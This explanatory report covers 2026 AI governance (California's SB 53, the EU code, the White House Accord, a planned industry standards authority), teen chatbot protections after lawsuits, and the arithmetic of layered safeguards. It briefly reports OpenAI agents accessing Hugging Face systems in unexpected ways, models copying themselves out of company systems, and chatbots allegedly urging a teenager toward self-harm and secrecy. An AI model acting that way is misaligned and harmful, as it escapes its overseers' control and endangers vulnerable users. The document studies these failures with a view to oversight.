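SB 53 legally binds a large developer to its own framework. Suppose a company's framework promises that outsiders will test whether each new model can help people make biological weapons, and the company skips one model. Before 2026 the company would have faced criticism, but now the attorney general can take it to court. The state didn't have to invent the test, and the company can improve it without waiting for legislators to change the law.

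However, a company can reduce its legal risk by promising less, because a framework that promises testing "as appropriate" is very hard to violate. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, partly addresses this by requiring more detail than California does. Illinois has also passed a law on safety frameworks and transparency, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

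The EU's code gives companies less discretion. OpenAI took persuasion out of its framework in 2025, but it still has to assess harmful manipulation because it signed the code. Anthropic, which also signed, had narrowed its security standard to exclude sophisticated insiders, but the code requires every company's security goal to cover insiders, including a model that tries to copy itself out of the company's systems.

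Companies can choose whether to sign the code, but they must comply with the AI Act either way. Meta refused to sign, so it has to show that it complies in some other way, and it can expect more requests for information. This gives companies a practical reason to sign even if they dislike parts of the code.

California's penalties are much smaller than the EU's. For a company with $20 billion in annual revenue, California's maximum fine for one violation equals about 26 minutes of sales, while the EU's maximum would be $600 million, or 11 days of sales. A large developer could treat California's fine as a minor expense, although several violations would add up and a public lawsuit might cost more than the fine.

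### What the enforcers can see

Under the EU code, outside evaluators should get enough access to test a model seriously. This may include a version with most of its refusals removed, and the code recommends at least twenty business days of testing before release. An evaluator who has only a few days with the finished product may find very little.

California officials depend more on documents and on employees who speak up. SB 53 protects staff who assess or manage risks if they report a specific and substantial danger to the public. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reported that late amendments had narrowed who qualifies. Other California employees are still protected if they report a violation of the law. Neither protection covers an engineer outside the risk team who reports a danger that breaks no law, and new kinds of danger are likely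 to be ones that no law yet addresses.

*Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, describes California's SB 53 as a way to collect evidence before legislators commit to stricter rules. The state trusts companies to design their own risk management and then checks their claims. The report concludes that California still needs to strengthen its evaluation capacity. This is a serious weakness, because without that capacity the state can do little to verify what companies say. Attorney General Rob Bonta plans to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists", according to Jenner & Block's *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps*.

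Bonta's best-known AI investigation is of OpenAI. In August 2026 he announced a formal inquiry into the Hugging Face breach, and on September 29 his office served the company with a subpoena, a legal demand for information (California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026)). He went ahead even though another state office had decided that the breach fell below SB 53's reporting threshold, so companies can be investigated even over events they didn't have to report.

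In Europe, signatories were expected to comply from August 2025, but the Commission was not due to start enforcement until August 2026, so there has been little time for cases that would show how strictly it interprets the code.

Some Californian politicians already want more. Bonta and a state senator have introduced a bill to slow AI development, according to CBS News' *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails*. PYMNTS's *California Bill Would Put Safety Auditors Inside AI Labs* (2026) reported in December that lawmakers wanted to station independent auditors inside the companies that build the most advanced models. An auditor inside the company could notice a skipped test that published documents leave out.

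### The White House Accord

The Trump administration has so far relied on companies' promises. The White House Accord of September 29 is a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The signatories are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI. Amazon and Microsoft, both members of the Frontier Model Forum, did not sign.

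The accord originally had no dates. On December 3 the companies met the administration's AI task force and agreed on some, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, listed:

- By December 31, 2026, each company will form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a roadmap for technical safety controls.
- By January 31, 2027, each company will have minimum internal standards for those controls.
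- By the same day, each company will aim to have an independent committee of its board meet to review compliance.

The controls are supposed to ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Such access is close to what OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face. Within about five months of that failure, six companies, including a chipmaker, had committed to controls against this kind of behavior.

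The commitment is still far from a standard. Each company sets its own minimum standards, so there may be six different minimums, and an auditor could truthfully report that a company had met a weak rule of its own. The commitment also sets deadlines for hiring an auditor, but not for finishing the audit or publishing the findings.

The auditor's independence is another problem. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asked who audits the AI auditors. Desai runs a company that sells AI assurance and would benefit from strict rules on who may do the work, but the question is fair. An auditor that the company chooses and pays may be reluctant to risk losing the contract. It can also examine only what the company shows it. METR and Redwood Research, for example, agreed not to judge OpenAI's safeguards when they investigated the Hugging Face breach.

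A company that misses a deadline breaks no law, but it might annoy an administration that has other ways to put pressure on it. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House has considered giving the accord legal force. That possibility gives companies some reason to comply, especially if they think good behaviour now would lead to milder regulation later. Reporters should at least be able to check the December deadlines easily, by finding out whether each company has an external auditor on January 1.

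### How FINRA gets its power

The Standards Authority for Frontier AI, which Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up, could supply a common set of standards and a way to certify auditors, both of which the accord lacks. It is modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which writes and enforces rules for the American brokerage firms that fund it.

FINRA, often called a self-regulator, gets most of its power from the government. Federal law requires nearly every brokerage that deals with the public to join. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, supervises FINRA and must approve most of its rules. Because a brokerage can't leave and stay in business, FINRA can make demands that an ordinary trade association can't.

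| What FINRA can do | What makes it possible | What the planned AI authority would have |
|---|---|---|
| Regulate almost the whole industry | Compulsory membership | Companies that choose to join |
| Demand records and testimony | Members that refuse face punishment | Whatever access members agree to give |
| Fine, suspend or expel a firm | Expulsion generally ends a firm's business with the public | No announced powers, and no way to stop an expelled company from selling its model |
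| Point to outside supervision | The SEC can review its rules and decisions | No government oversight under the current plan |

The three companies could sign a contract that requires each to let inspectors in and to pay a penalty for breaking a rule. This would improve on a pledge because a court could enforce it. But a company could avoid future obligations by leaving, and it would be most tempted to leave when a rule was about to delay an important product. Large customers could make leaving more expensive by buying only from participating companies.

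An earlier version of the plan was much closer to FINRA. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a standards body that would test models for dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive abilities for up to 30 days before release. Participation would be voluntary at first, but once the process was shown to work, it would be required for releasing a model in the United States, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*. The administration was considering a similar independent regulator that month (Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026)).

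The government's part in the plan then stalled. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg reportedly advised President Trump against the idea (Gold, 2026, *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*). A draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the administration, according to Stan. The White House told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves before the government became more involved, according to Li's Chinese summary of The Information's reporting (2026, *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*). The companies' plan still follows FINRA's form, but without a law like the one that gives FINRA its authority.

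### What the planned authority would do

According to Li, the authority would set rules for testing, incident reports and auditors, and spell out how companies should carry out safety promises they have already made. This last task may be its most valuable, because an auditor can't apply a word such as "significant" until somebody defines it.

The working group had not decided whether the authority should also test models itself. The US government's AI testing center already does some testing, but some members doubted that it had the resources for the work ahead. The group was considering well-known people to lead the authority, including former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice. Possible scientific advisers included Beth Barnes, who founded METR. Some people on the list had not yet been approached, so the list is better evidence of the reputation the companies want than of who will run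 the authority.

The Council on Foreign Relations article, by three former officials and policy researchers, discusses a body supervised by the SEC and lists problems that would be worse without that supervision. Credit-rating agencies took fees from the companies whose debt they rated, and the 2008 financial crisis badly damaged trust in them. FINRA reduces such conflicts by requiring more public members than industry members on its board, though even public members can gradually adopt the industry's view. A body that tests every leading model before release would also attract spies.

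The science of testing advanced AI is also unsettled. FINRA's inspectors can check whether a broker kept a client's money in the right account, but an AI inspector may run a good test and still not know whether the model would help a criminal, and the model may change a month later. Giving the planned authority FINRA's legal powers would not solve this, and might make it worse if a company could use an official certificate to defend a model that should not have passed.

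Bill Gates said in September that self-regulation was not enough for AI, Stan reported. Someone who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum told The Information that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to public concern by creating another institution. The planned authority could answer that criticism by publishing one refusal to certify a founding member's model.

### The Dumfries House Principles

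The most general of the late-2026 agreements began in September, when King Charles invited AI leaders to Dumfries House in Scotland to discuss whether they could agree on common principles. After confidential talks, the Ditchley Foundation, a British organisation that hosts policy discussions, published the resulting principles on December 4. People from Google DeepMind, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon contributed, according to the foundation's *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026).

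The ten principles call for AI to serve people and the environment, for "prudence at the frontier", and for a fair distribution of AI's benefits and burdens. They also call for humans to remain responsible for the most consequential decisions, according to The Straits Times' *King Charles and tech giants set out principles for human-centred AI* (2026). Ditchley says the principles are not meant to prescribe a regulatory system, so it would be unfair to criticise them for failing as one.

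Shared guidelines could influence companies by giving employees and journalists something to quote. But people can interpret a word like "prudence" differently until somebody defines it. John Lazar, president of the Royal Academy of Engineering, said engineers now had to turn the principles into practice, including by making clear who is accountable at each stage of a system's life. A company could begin by naming the person who can stop a release, which would let outsiders check whether that person had been consulted.

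### Do large companies write rules for their own benefit?

A company that helps write a rule can choose one that it already follows and that would be expensive for its competitors. Suppose complying with a standard requires a team that costs $10 million a year. That is 0.05% of revenue for a company that earns $20 billion, and 20% for a startup that earns $50 million. This can happen without bad intentions, because the large company's experts may recommend what works in a company like theirs.

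Developers of open-weight models object that they can't meet a standard requiring account monitoring once people run the model on their own computers. Li reports a worry that the planned authority could become a barrier to entry and leave open-model developers with little say in the standards. Cautious customers may refuse to buy anything without a private certificate, even when no law requires one.

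Thresholds can exempt small companies from some rules. SB 53 reserves its strictest duties for developers with more than $500 million in revenue, so a startup with less revenue would not face them even if it trained a very large model. The planned authority would probably leave Meta and many open-model developers out of its first round of evaluations, but it could include them later if their models became capable enough.

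Exemptions carry a safety risk. Open models have recently matched the cyber abilities of leading closed models within months, so a threshold that protects a small developer may also exempt a model as dangerous as last spring's regulated models. It also matters who can change the threshold. In California, a state department can recommend new definitions of a frontier model or a large developer, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. Under the current plan for the private authority, the body that the three large companies set up would decide which models need evaluation.

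Defenders of industry-written rules also point out that the companies have most of the experts. The Council on Foreign Relations article likewise describes expertise as increasingly concentrated in the private sector. For example, since working on *Trust but Verify*, one writer has joined Anthropic and one adviser has joined OpenAI, though another writer has gone to the California office that receives incident reports. A standards body that excluded everyone with ties to a large developer would have trouble finding staff.

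A company's experts can explain what a test costs and what problems it finds without deciding who has to take it. The Council on Foreign Relations article recommends separating these two jobs. Under its proposal, only funders outside the industry would pay for writing the standards, while AI companies would help fund shared testing tools. This seems better than either trusting the large companies or excluding them, although someone would have to find the outside money.

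Large companies have also often opposed regulation. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reported that SB 53 became weaker after the technology industry lobbied. If strict rules mainly hurt small competitors, the largest companies should have welcomed them. The lobbying isn't conclusive, because a company can resist a law that would let people sue it and still favour a certificate that its rivals can't get. The charge that rules mainly hurt small competitors therefore seems stronger against the planned authority than against SB 53, which legislators wrote and whose thresholds spare most small developers.

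Better evidence would help to decide individual cases:

- **Cost by size.** Companies could report what they spend on each requirement, so that researchers can compare the share of revenue at large and small developers.
- **Who proposed the rule.** A clause deserves more suspicion if its sponsor already complied and its competitors did not.
- **Whether it works elsewhere.** Testers could apply the same safeguard to a small company's product and count how much misuse it prevents there.
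- **Changes in behaviour.** Developers that stop just short of 10²⁶ operations, or cancel open releases after a standard appears, would suggest that the burden is real. So few companies train such models that this evidence would be hard to interpret.

The critics would have a stronger case if an expensive rule prevented little misuse outside its sponsor's own product. If the rule prevents a lot of misuse and small developers struggle to pay for it, that is a reason to offer them help or a cheaper method, but a weak reason to drop the rule. The drafting history should be the easiest evidence to get. The Frontier Model Forum published its members' original clauses alongside its common biological threshold, and the new authority could do the same for every standard it writes.

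## How protections for teenagers spread across chatbots

Protections for teenagers spread from a few chatbot companies to state law in about two years. Nobody published a drafting history like the one for the biological threshold, so the evidence of who influenced whom comes from dates, the companies' explanations and the laws.

### What the families alleged

In October 2024 Megan Garcia of Florida sued Character.AI, where users talk to AI characters mostly created by other users. Her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, had died by suicide, and she blamed his long, intimate conversations with the characters. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*, reports that the parties settled, so no court decided whether she was right. Two families in Texas also sued, alleging that a chatbot had told one child to harm himself and encouraged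 violence against his parents (Nolan (2025), in *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits*).

In 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a teenager, sued OpenAI over his death. They alleged that ChatGPT had drawn him deeper into hopelessness and urged him not to talk to adults about it, according to 404 Media's *ChatGPT will guess your age and might require ID for age verification*. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) report in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that California's courts have combined many of the private suits against the company into one proceeding.

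Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on October 14, 2026, after Florida sued in June. The eight states mainly accuse the company of claiming, without good grounds, that its products were safe. A state could win on that point without proving what caused any particular death. The states also cite the age rating of 12 or 13 and over that OpenAI gave its app, and argue that some of its safeguards are easy to get around.

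### Why long conversations are harder

The most useful technical finding came from OpenAI, which acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025) that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations. ChatGPT might correctly refer someone to a crisis line at first and then, many messages later, give an answer that its training should have prevented. OpenAI explained that parts of the safety training may weaken as the conversation grows. It had also found that its classifiers sometimes let harmful content through because they underestimated how serious it was.

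OpenAI gave no failure rate and did not specify how long a conversation had to be for the weakness to appear. The admission is still credible, because a company has little reason to invent such a weakness while families are suing it. Other developers can check for the same problem by adding long conversations to safety tests that use only short ones.

A week later, OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* announced that the company would send sensitive conversations to its reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer. The company later consulted more than 170 mental health experts and retrained its default model. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* reports that this led to 65% to 80% fewer responses that fell short of the behaviour the company wanted.

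Some warning signs are spread over several conversations. A person may mention despair on Monday and ask an ordinary-looking question on Thursday, when the chatbot no longer has Monday's messages in front of it. OpenAI's remedy, which it described in OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026), is the safety summary:

1. A model trained for the task writes a short factual note when a conversation contains a serious warning sign.
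2. The system keeps the note for a limited time.
3. If a later conversation raises a related concern, ChatGPT receives the note and can answer more cautiously.

OpenAI tested its changes on simulated high-risk conversations. In long single conversations, safe responses improved by 50% in suicide and self-harm cases and by 16% in cases of possible harm to others. Across several conversations, the gains on the default model were 39% and 52%, respectively. OpenAI did not give the starting rates, so the figures are hard to interpret. If the 50% is a relative gain, safe responses could have risen from 40% to 60% of conversations, which would still leave four in ten without a safe response, or from 60% to 90%.

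The notes scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance and 4.34 for factual accuracy in more than 4,000 evaluations. The lower accuracy score is a concern because a mistaken note could make ChatGPT respond cautiously to someone who is in no danger. In ordinary chats, however, users showed no meaningful preference between answers with and without the notes.

OpenAI says it may later try similar methods for biology and cybersecurity. Distress that shows only over several days and a forbidden project split into innocent-looking questions are both hard to detect from a single message, so a safeguard built for people in crisis could also catch attackers.

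### Crisis referral and parental controls

Crisis referral is the simplest measure. OpenAI trains ChatGPT to direct people who express suicidal intent to the 988 crisis line in the United States, Samaritans in Britain, or a directory of helplines elsewhere. Character.AI shows a link to a crisis line when a conversation touches on self-harm or suicide. A referral helps only if the chatbot recognises the danger and the person contacts the helpline.

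Human reviewers at OpenAI may contact the police about an imminent threat to other people. In August 2025 the company said it was not reporting self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for users' privacy.

Parental controls can involve someone who knows the teenager. A parent who links an account to the teenager's can set hours when ChatGPT is unavailable or turn off its memory, and gets an alert if the system detects signs of acute distress. In August 2026 OpenAI added alerts about eating disorders. Parents can't read the conversations, according to OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT*. These protections don't cover a teenager whose parents never link an account.

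OpenAI has since extended the idea to adults. Its *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* describes how an adult can choose someone for the company to notify with a message explaining how to help.

### Estimating a user's age

Most of the other protections depend on knowing who is under 18. Many children give a false date of birth, so OpenAI began to estimate ages in January 2026. The process has four steps:

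1. The user states an age when signing up.
2. A model looks at how long the account has existed, when and how the person uses it, and the general topics of conversation.
3. If the model estimates that the user is under 18, or is not confident, ChatGPT applies the teen protections.
4. An adult whom the model has misjudged can send a selfie or an identity document to Persona, an outside company, to have the protections removed.

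OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) lists defaulting to a safer experience as the third step. EMARKETER's *Character AI cuts off chatbot access for minors amid safety push* reported that Character.AI also built an age model, which relies partly on the type of character a user chooses to talk to.

OpenAI's age-prediction system misclassified about 12% of minors as adults, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by The Decoder. ChatGPT had about 100 million underage users a week, so at that rate 12 million teenagers would get the adult version. The error rate came out during an argument over a planned "Adult Mode" with erotic content. OpenAI's own wellbeing advisers unanimously opposed the mode, and the company postponed it indefinitely.

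ChatGPT placed some adults in its teen version, according to TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring*. If OpenAI treats more users of uncertain age as teenagers, fewer children will get the adult version, but more adults will have to prove their age.

### Character.AI and OpenAI drew different lessons

Character.AI first added more moderation and better detection of self-harm, around the time of Garcia's lawsuit (TechRadar's *Character.AI institutes new safety measures for AI chatbot conversations*). It then stopped its characters from having romantic conversations with teenagers, planned controls to show parents which characters their children talked to, and began reminding all users when they had been chatting for an hour (TechRadar's *Character.AI won't let its chatbots get romantic with teenagers anymore*).

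In October 2025, Character.AI decided to end open-ended chat for minors by November 25 rather than keep trying to make it safe. Until then, it limited them to two hours of chat a day and reduced that limit over the following weeks. Teenagers could still make videos and stories with the characters. SiliconANGLE (2025) quotes the company's concern about how open-ended chat might affect teenagers "even when content controls work perfectly". If that concern is right, a better classifier would not solve the problem, because the harm could come from the relationship with a character rather than from any one message.

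OpenAI kept open-ended chat for teenagers but changed how the chatbot behaves. In August 2026 it launched ChatGPT for Teens, a version for users aged 13 to 17. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) says the chatbot should not use romantic language, encourage emotional dependence or imply that it has feelings. The chatbot also reminds users to take breaks and steers those who seem to be avoiding their homework towards a step-by-step study mode.

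It is hard to say which company was right. Character.AI's announcement cited no internal safety research, as Futurism's *Scratch That* pointed out, and OpenAI's figures come from its own tests. The products also differ, because companionship is much of what Character.AI offers, while a chatbot that helps with algebra is useful to a teenager without it.

According to SiliconANGLE, the ban would force about 10% of Character.AI's 20 million users to leave. The company filed for bankruptcy in October 2026, and *An Update on Character.ai* (2026) blamed "significant legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds". It did not say how much the ban had contributed, so competitors can't tell whether protecting teenagers this way caused the business to fail.

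### From company measures to state laws

California's SB 243, which took effect on January 1, 2026, required operators of companion chatbots to disclose that users were talking to an AI and to have a protocol for suicide and self-harm. For users they knew were minors, operators also had to give a break reminder every three hours and take reasonable steps to prevent sexually explicit content. The reminder requirement was weaker than Character.AI's earlier voluntary promise to give all users a reminder after one hour.

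California's earlier provisions depended on whether a company knew a user was a minor, so a company that never checked ages had few duties to minors. California replaced those provisions with SB 1119, known as Adam's Law, which Governor Newsom signed on September 10, 2026. Eichen and Leong (2026) explain in *Adam's Law* that operators must now determine every user's age or apply the protections for minors to everyone. Phones and computers will ask for a user's age at setup and pass an age bracket to the app. For web browser users, the proposed rules would accept facial age estimation or an identity document, but not a user's own statement of their age.

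Most of the new duties begin on July 1, 2027. Companies that allow children will have to:

- assess the risks before they release a new or substantially changed chatbot;
- publish a child safety policy;
- notify a linked parent, or give the child a direct way to reach a crisis line, when they find a credible and imminent threat of suicide or self-harm;
- turn off lasting memory of conversations by default;
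- submit to independent audits.

A company that identifies and excludes minors only has to check ages and publish how it does so. The law therefore allows both Character.AI's approach and OpenAI's. The rule on memory could conflict with OpenAI's safety summaries, which carry information from one conversation to the next to protect users. OpenAI says the summaries are not general long-term memory, but a regulator may have to decide whether that distinction satisfies the rule.

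New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed a similar law on October 28. It bars twelve categories of features for minors, including chatbots that pretend to be human or encourage self-harm, and takes effect on January 1, 2027 (LaCasse, *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*). The attorney general can seek up to $25,000 per violation. According to Bot Mutiny's *New York Bans Unsafe AI Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026), a chatbot for research or technical help is exempt only if it can't discuss other topics. A homework helper that will also discuss a breakup would probably be covered, even though the first lawsuits were about a companion app.

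The table separates steps where somebody acknowledged an influence from steps that merely came later.

| Date | Step | Link to earlier events |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Character.AI adds moderation and self-harm detection | Influence likely: the company linked to the changes in a message of condolence to Setzer's family |
| August 2025 | OpenAI describes its weaknesses and plans more protection for teenagers | Influence partly stated: it mentioned "recent heartbreaking cases" but no lawsuit |
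| By October 2025 | The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) questions seven companies about chatbots and children | Sequence only |
| October 2025 | Character.AI announces the end of open-ended chat for minors | Influence stated: it cited regulators, news reports, parents and safety experts, but not the lawsuits |
| By October 2025 | Meta announces that parents will be able to block its AI characters | Sequence only, after reports about Meta's own rules for chats with children |
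| January 2026 | SB 243 takes effect | Sequence only |
| January 2026 | OpenAI begins age prediction | Influence of its own earlier principles stated, but not of another company |
| August 2026 | OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Teens | Sequence only, though ABC11's *OpenAI introduces 'ChatGPT for Teens' experience amid scrutiny over child safety* (2026) set it against the lawsuits |
| September 2026 | California passes Adam's Law | Influence clear: it keeps SB 243's definition and replaces its rules for minors |
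| October 2026 | New York passes its law | Influence from another field: Hochul presented it as building on a state law about social media feeds |

None of these steps is evidence that one company copied another. OpenAI and Meta may have adopted parental controls because they faced the same public anger, or because such controls were already common on social media. The lessons could plausibly have spread through the FTC's inquiry, which put several competitors under scrutiny at once. Character.AI cited regulators' questions, but Nolan does not report that the company named the FTC.

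If companies added protections for teenagers mainly because regulators pressured them, small companies that regulators haven't noticed may have changed very little. They could still use what the larger ones publish. OpenAI has released its principles for users under 18, and in August 2026 it began to report how its models perform on teen safety tests, which cover subjects such as self-harm, eating disorders and violence. It also offers gpt-oss-safeguard, an open-weight classifier that checks text against a policy the developer supplies. A small company could write its own policy for teenagers and run the classifier on its chatbot's answers, although it would still need a way to know which users are teenagers. Character.AI promised to fund an independent nonprofit, the AI Safety Lab, to work on safety in AI entertainment, according to MLex (2025). After the bankruptcy, the lab may need another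 source of funding.

### What outside tests found

In 2025, researchers from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a watchdog group, posed as vulnerable 13-year-olds and asked ChatGPT about drugs, eating disorders and self-harm. Ortutay (2026) recalls in *OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Teens, promising a more age-appropriate chatbot* that ChatGPT typically warned them but then gave detailed, personalised answers anyway. The group classified more than half of 1,200 responses as dangerous, and a test that counted only warnings would have missed most of the problem.

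The results describe ChatGPT before OpenAI introduced age prediction and the teen version, so they are a useful baseline but do not measure the product teenagers use now. The researchers also deliberately asked for harmful material, so the failure rate does not show how often ordinary teenagers receive it.

In the month that Character.AI announced its ban, a reporter from the Bureau of Investigative Journalism told one of its characters, modelled on a convicted sex offender, that she was a child, and it continued to flirt with her. One conversation can't establish a failure rate, but this one shows that the system did not act on a plain statement of age. Character.AI later removed that character and several others. The eSafety Commissioner, Australia's online safety regulator, now tells parents that users under 18 have been unable to hold open-ended chats since November 25, 2025 (eSafety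 Commissioner). That describes the company's rule, but only a test with underage accounts would show how many still get through.

A fair comparison would use the same simulated teenagers on several chatbots, in short and very long conversations. Some accounts should give a true age and others a false one, so that testers can distinguish failures of age estimation from failures of the teen version. Testers should also include adults and count how many each chatbot wrongly restricts. The audits under Adam's Law could supply some of this data from 2027, if California makes them similar enough to compare.

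### Privacy and access to help

A company has to examine all its users to find the teenagers. OpenAI predicts users' ages from what they talk about and when, which spares most adults from showing identification. Adults who object can verify their age with Persona instead. OpenAI says it receives only a date of birth or an age estimate, and that Persona deletes the selfie or document within seven days. TechRadar complained that people who had done nothing wrong still had to provide more personal information to correct the company's mistake.

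New York and California are trying to limit how much privacy people lose when they prove their age. New York requires providers to offer at least one method that doesn't involve a government document, and to delete the age data after verification. California's proposed rules allow cryptographic methods that confirm whether someone is a minor without revealing anything else.

Alerting a parent may bring help in time, but a teenager who expects an alert may stop confiding in the chatbot, and some teenagers are in distress because of their parents. Adam's Law deals with this fairly well by letting the company offer a direct route to a crisis line instead of notifying a parent. OpenAI was also considering letting teenagers choose a trusted emergency contact, with parental oversight.

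Axios' *OpenAI debuts ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) predicted that the new version would revive the debate among critics about whether teenagers should use chatbots at all. Ortutay cites a 2025 study by Common Sense Media, a group that studies children's use of media, which found that more than 70% of American teenagers had turned to AI chatbots for companionship and half used them regularly. The group also assessed Character.AI's risks and thought the characters might help with loneliness, but cautioned that the evidence was shaky and that teenagers could form unhealthy attachments.

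Meetali Jain, a lawyer for several of the families suing Character.AI, called its ban a "good first step" but said the company had not addressed how suddenly losing the characters might affect teenagers who had come to depend on them. The gradual reduction in hours partly addressed this, but it lasted less than a month.

Jain also objected that the features that make people dependent affect adults too. This is a good argument for starting with safeguards that don't depend on age. Crisis referral, checks during long conversations and break reminders can protect a 17-year-old mistaken for an adult, as well as a 30-year-old in the same state of mind. Rules that would be unreasonable for adults, such as a ban on romantic role-play, still require age estimation, and a 12% error rate leaves many teenagers without those protections.

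## How much protection several safeguards give together

OpenAI's age estimation reportedly misclassified about 12% of minors as adults, but a teenager it missed could still get a referral to a crisis line. The number of teenagers who get neither protection depends on how often both safeguards fail for the same person. A hospital has a similar problem when it relies on both a chatbot's classifiers and its own security updates.

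Nuclear plants also rely on defence in depth, combining reliable equipment with monitoring and emergency plans. The psychologist James Reason compared such safeguards to slices of Swiss cheese. The holes in each slice are the conditions in which that safeguard fails, and an accident normally happens only when holes in all the slices line up.

The protection that several safeguards give together depends heavily on how often they fail at the same time. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, imagine ten safety techniques that each fail 10% of the time. If the techniques fail independently, all ten fail together in one of every ten billion cases. If they always fail together, the risk is still 10%, and the other nine techniques add no protection.

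### Multiplying miss rates

A safeguard's miss rate is the share of harmful attempts that it fails to stop. Suppose 1,000 people try to use a chatbot to attack a hospital. The numbers are illustrative:

1. The chatbot's classifier misses 10% of the attempts, so 100 get through.
2. Account monitoring misses 20% of those, which leaves 20.
3. The hospital has not yet repaired the flaw in 30% of the remaining cases, so 6 attempts succeed.

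If the miss rates are m₁, m₂ and m₃, a harmful attempt gets past all three safeguards with probability m₁ × m₂ × m₃. Here that is 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.006, or 0.6%, so three fairly weak safeguards together stop more than 99% of attempts.

A persistent attacker can still get past them. Each attempt fails with probability 0.994, so 100 independent attempts all fail with probability 0.994¹⁰⁰, or about 0.55. The chance of at least one success is therefore about 45% after 100 attempts and about 95% after 500. If the company closes the account after ten attempts, the chance is only about 6%, so a limit on attempts can be as valuable as a better classifier.

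Real attempts are not independent. Someone who repeats the same blocked question gains little, while someone who learns from each refusal will do better than the formula predicts.

### When safeguards fail together

The multiplication also assumes that the safeguards fail independently. Step 2 is correct only if account monitoring misses 20% of the people the classifier missed. If those people are unusually careful, monitoring may miss a much larger share of them than of attackers in general.

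For two safeguards with the same miss rate p, the correction takes three steps:

1. Let X be 1 when one safeguard misses and 0 when it does not, and let Y record the same for the other. The probability that both miss is the average of X × Y.
2. That average equals p × p plus the covariance of X and Y, which measures how far they vary together.
3. The covariance equals the correlation r times the two standard deviations. Each standard deviation is the square root of p(1 − p), so the covariance is r × p(1 − p).

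Both safeguards therefore miss with probability p² + r p(1 − p). The table uses an illustrative miss rate of 10% for each.

| Correlation r | Both miss | Share of one safeguard's misses that the other also misses |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 10% |
| 0.3 | 3.7% | 37% |
| 0.6 | 6.4% | 64% |
| 1 | 10% | 100% |

Even a modest correlation of 0.3 nearly quadruples the number of attempts that pass both safeguards.

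Safeguards can have correlated failures even when they have no connection to each other, because some cases are hard for all of them. Suppose nine in ten attacks are easy to recognise and the rest are hard, and each filter misses 5% of the easy attacks and 55% of the hard ones. Each filter then misses 10% of attacks overall. Two filters both miss about 3.3%, compared with 1% if their failures were independent. Adding a third similar filter reduces this only to about 1.7%, compared with 0.1% under independence. These numbers are invented too, but a company can get less from each filter it adds for the same reason.

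*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) uses the same covariance to study AI models that check code written by other models. It proposes dividing the observed rate of joint failure by the rate expected if the failures were independent. A ratio of 1 means they are independent, and a higher ratio means the models fail together more often than they would by chance. In the example of easy and hard attacks, the ratio is about 3.3 for two filters and about 17 for three.

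A developer can avoid assuming that safeguards fail independently by testing each one on the attacks that the earlier ones missed. If the classifier misses 10% of attacks and monitoring misses 37% of those, 3.7% of all attacks get past both. Miss rates measured this way can always be multiplied. The difficulty is that the classifier's developer has to share the attacks the classifier missed with whoever tests the next safeguard.

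### What extra filters cost

Adding filters also blocks more legitimate messages. Suppose that each of three filters wrongly flags 1% of legitimate messages, and one flag is enough to block a message. If the filters' errors are independent, a legitimate message passes all three with probability 0.99³, so about 3% are blocked. Correlated errors lower this figure, because the filters then wrongly flag more of the same messages.

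Harmful requests are rare, so even a small false-alarm rate can affect far more innocent users than attackers. If a service receives a million legitimate messages and 100 harmful ones, the three example filters block nearly 30,000 legitimate messages while stopping at most 100 harmful ones.

A company could block a message only when two filters agree. If each filter wrongly flags 1% of legitimate messages and their errors are independent, the company would wrongly block only 0.01% of legitimate messages. But a harmful message would pass if either filter missed it. If each filter misses 10% of harmful messages, about 19% would get through, compared with 1% if either filter could block a message alone.

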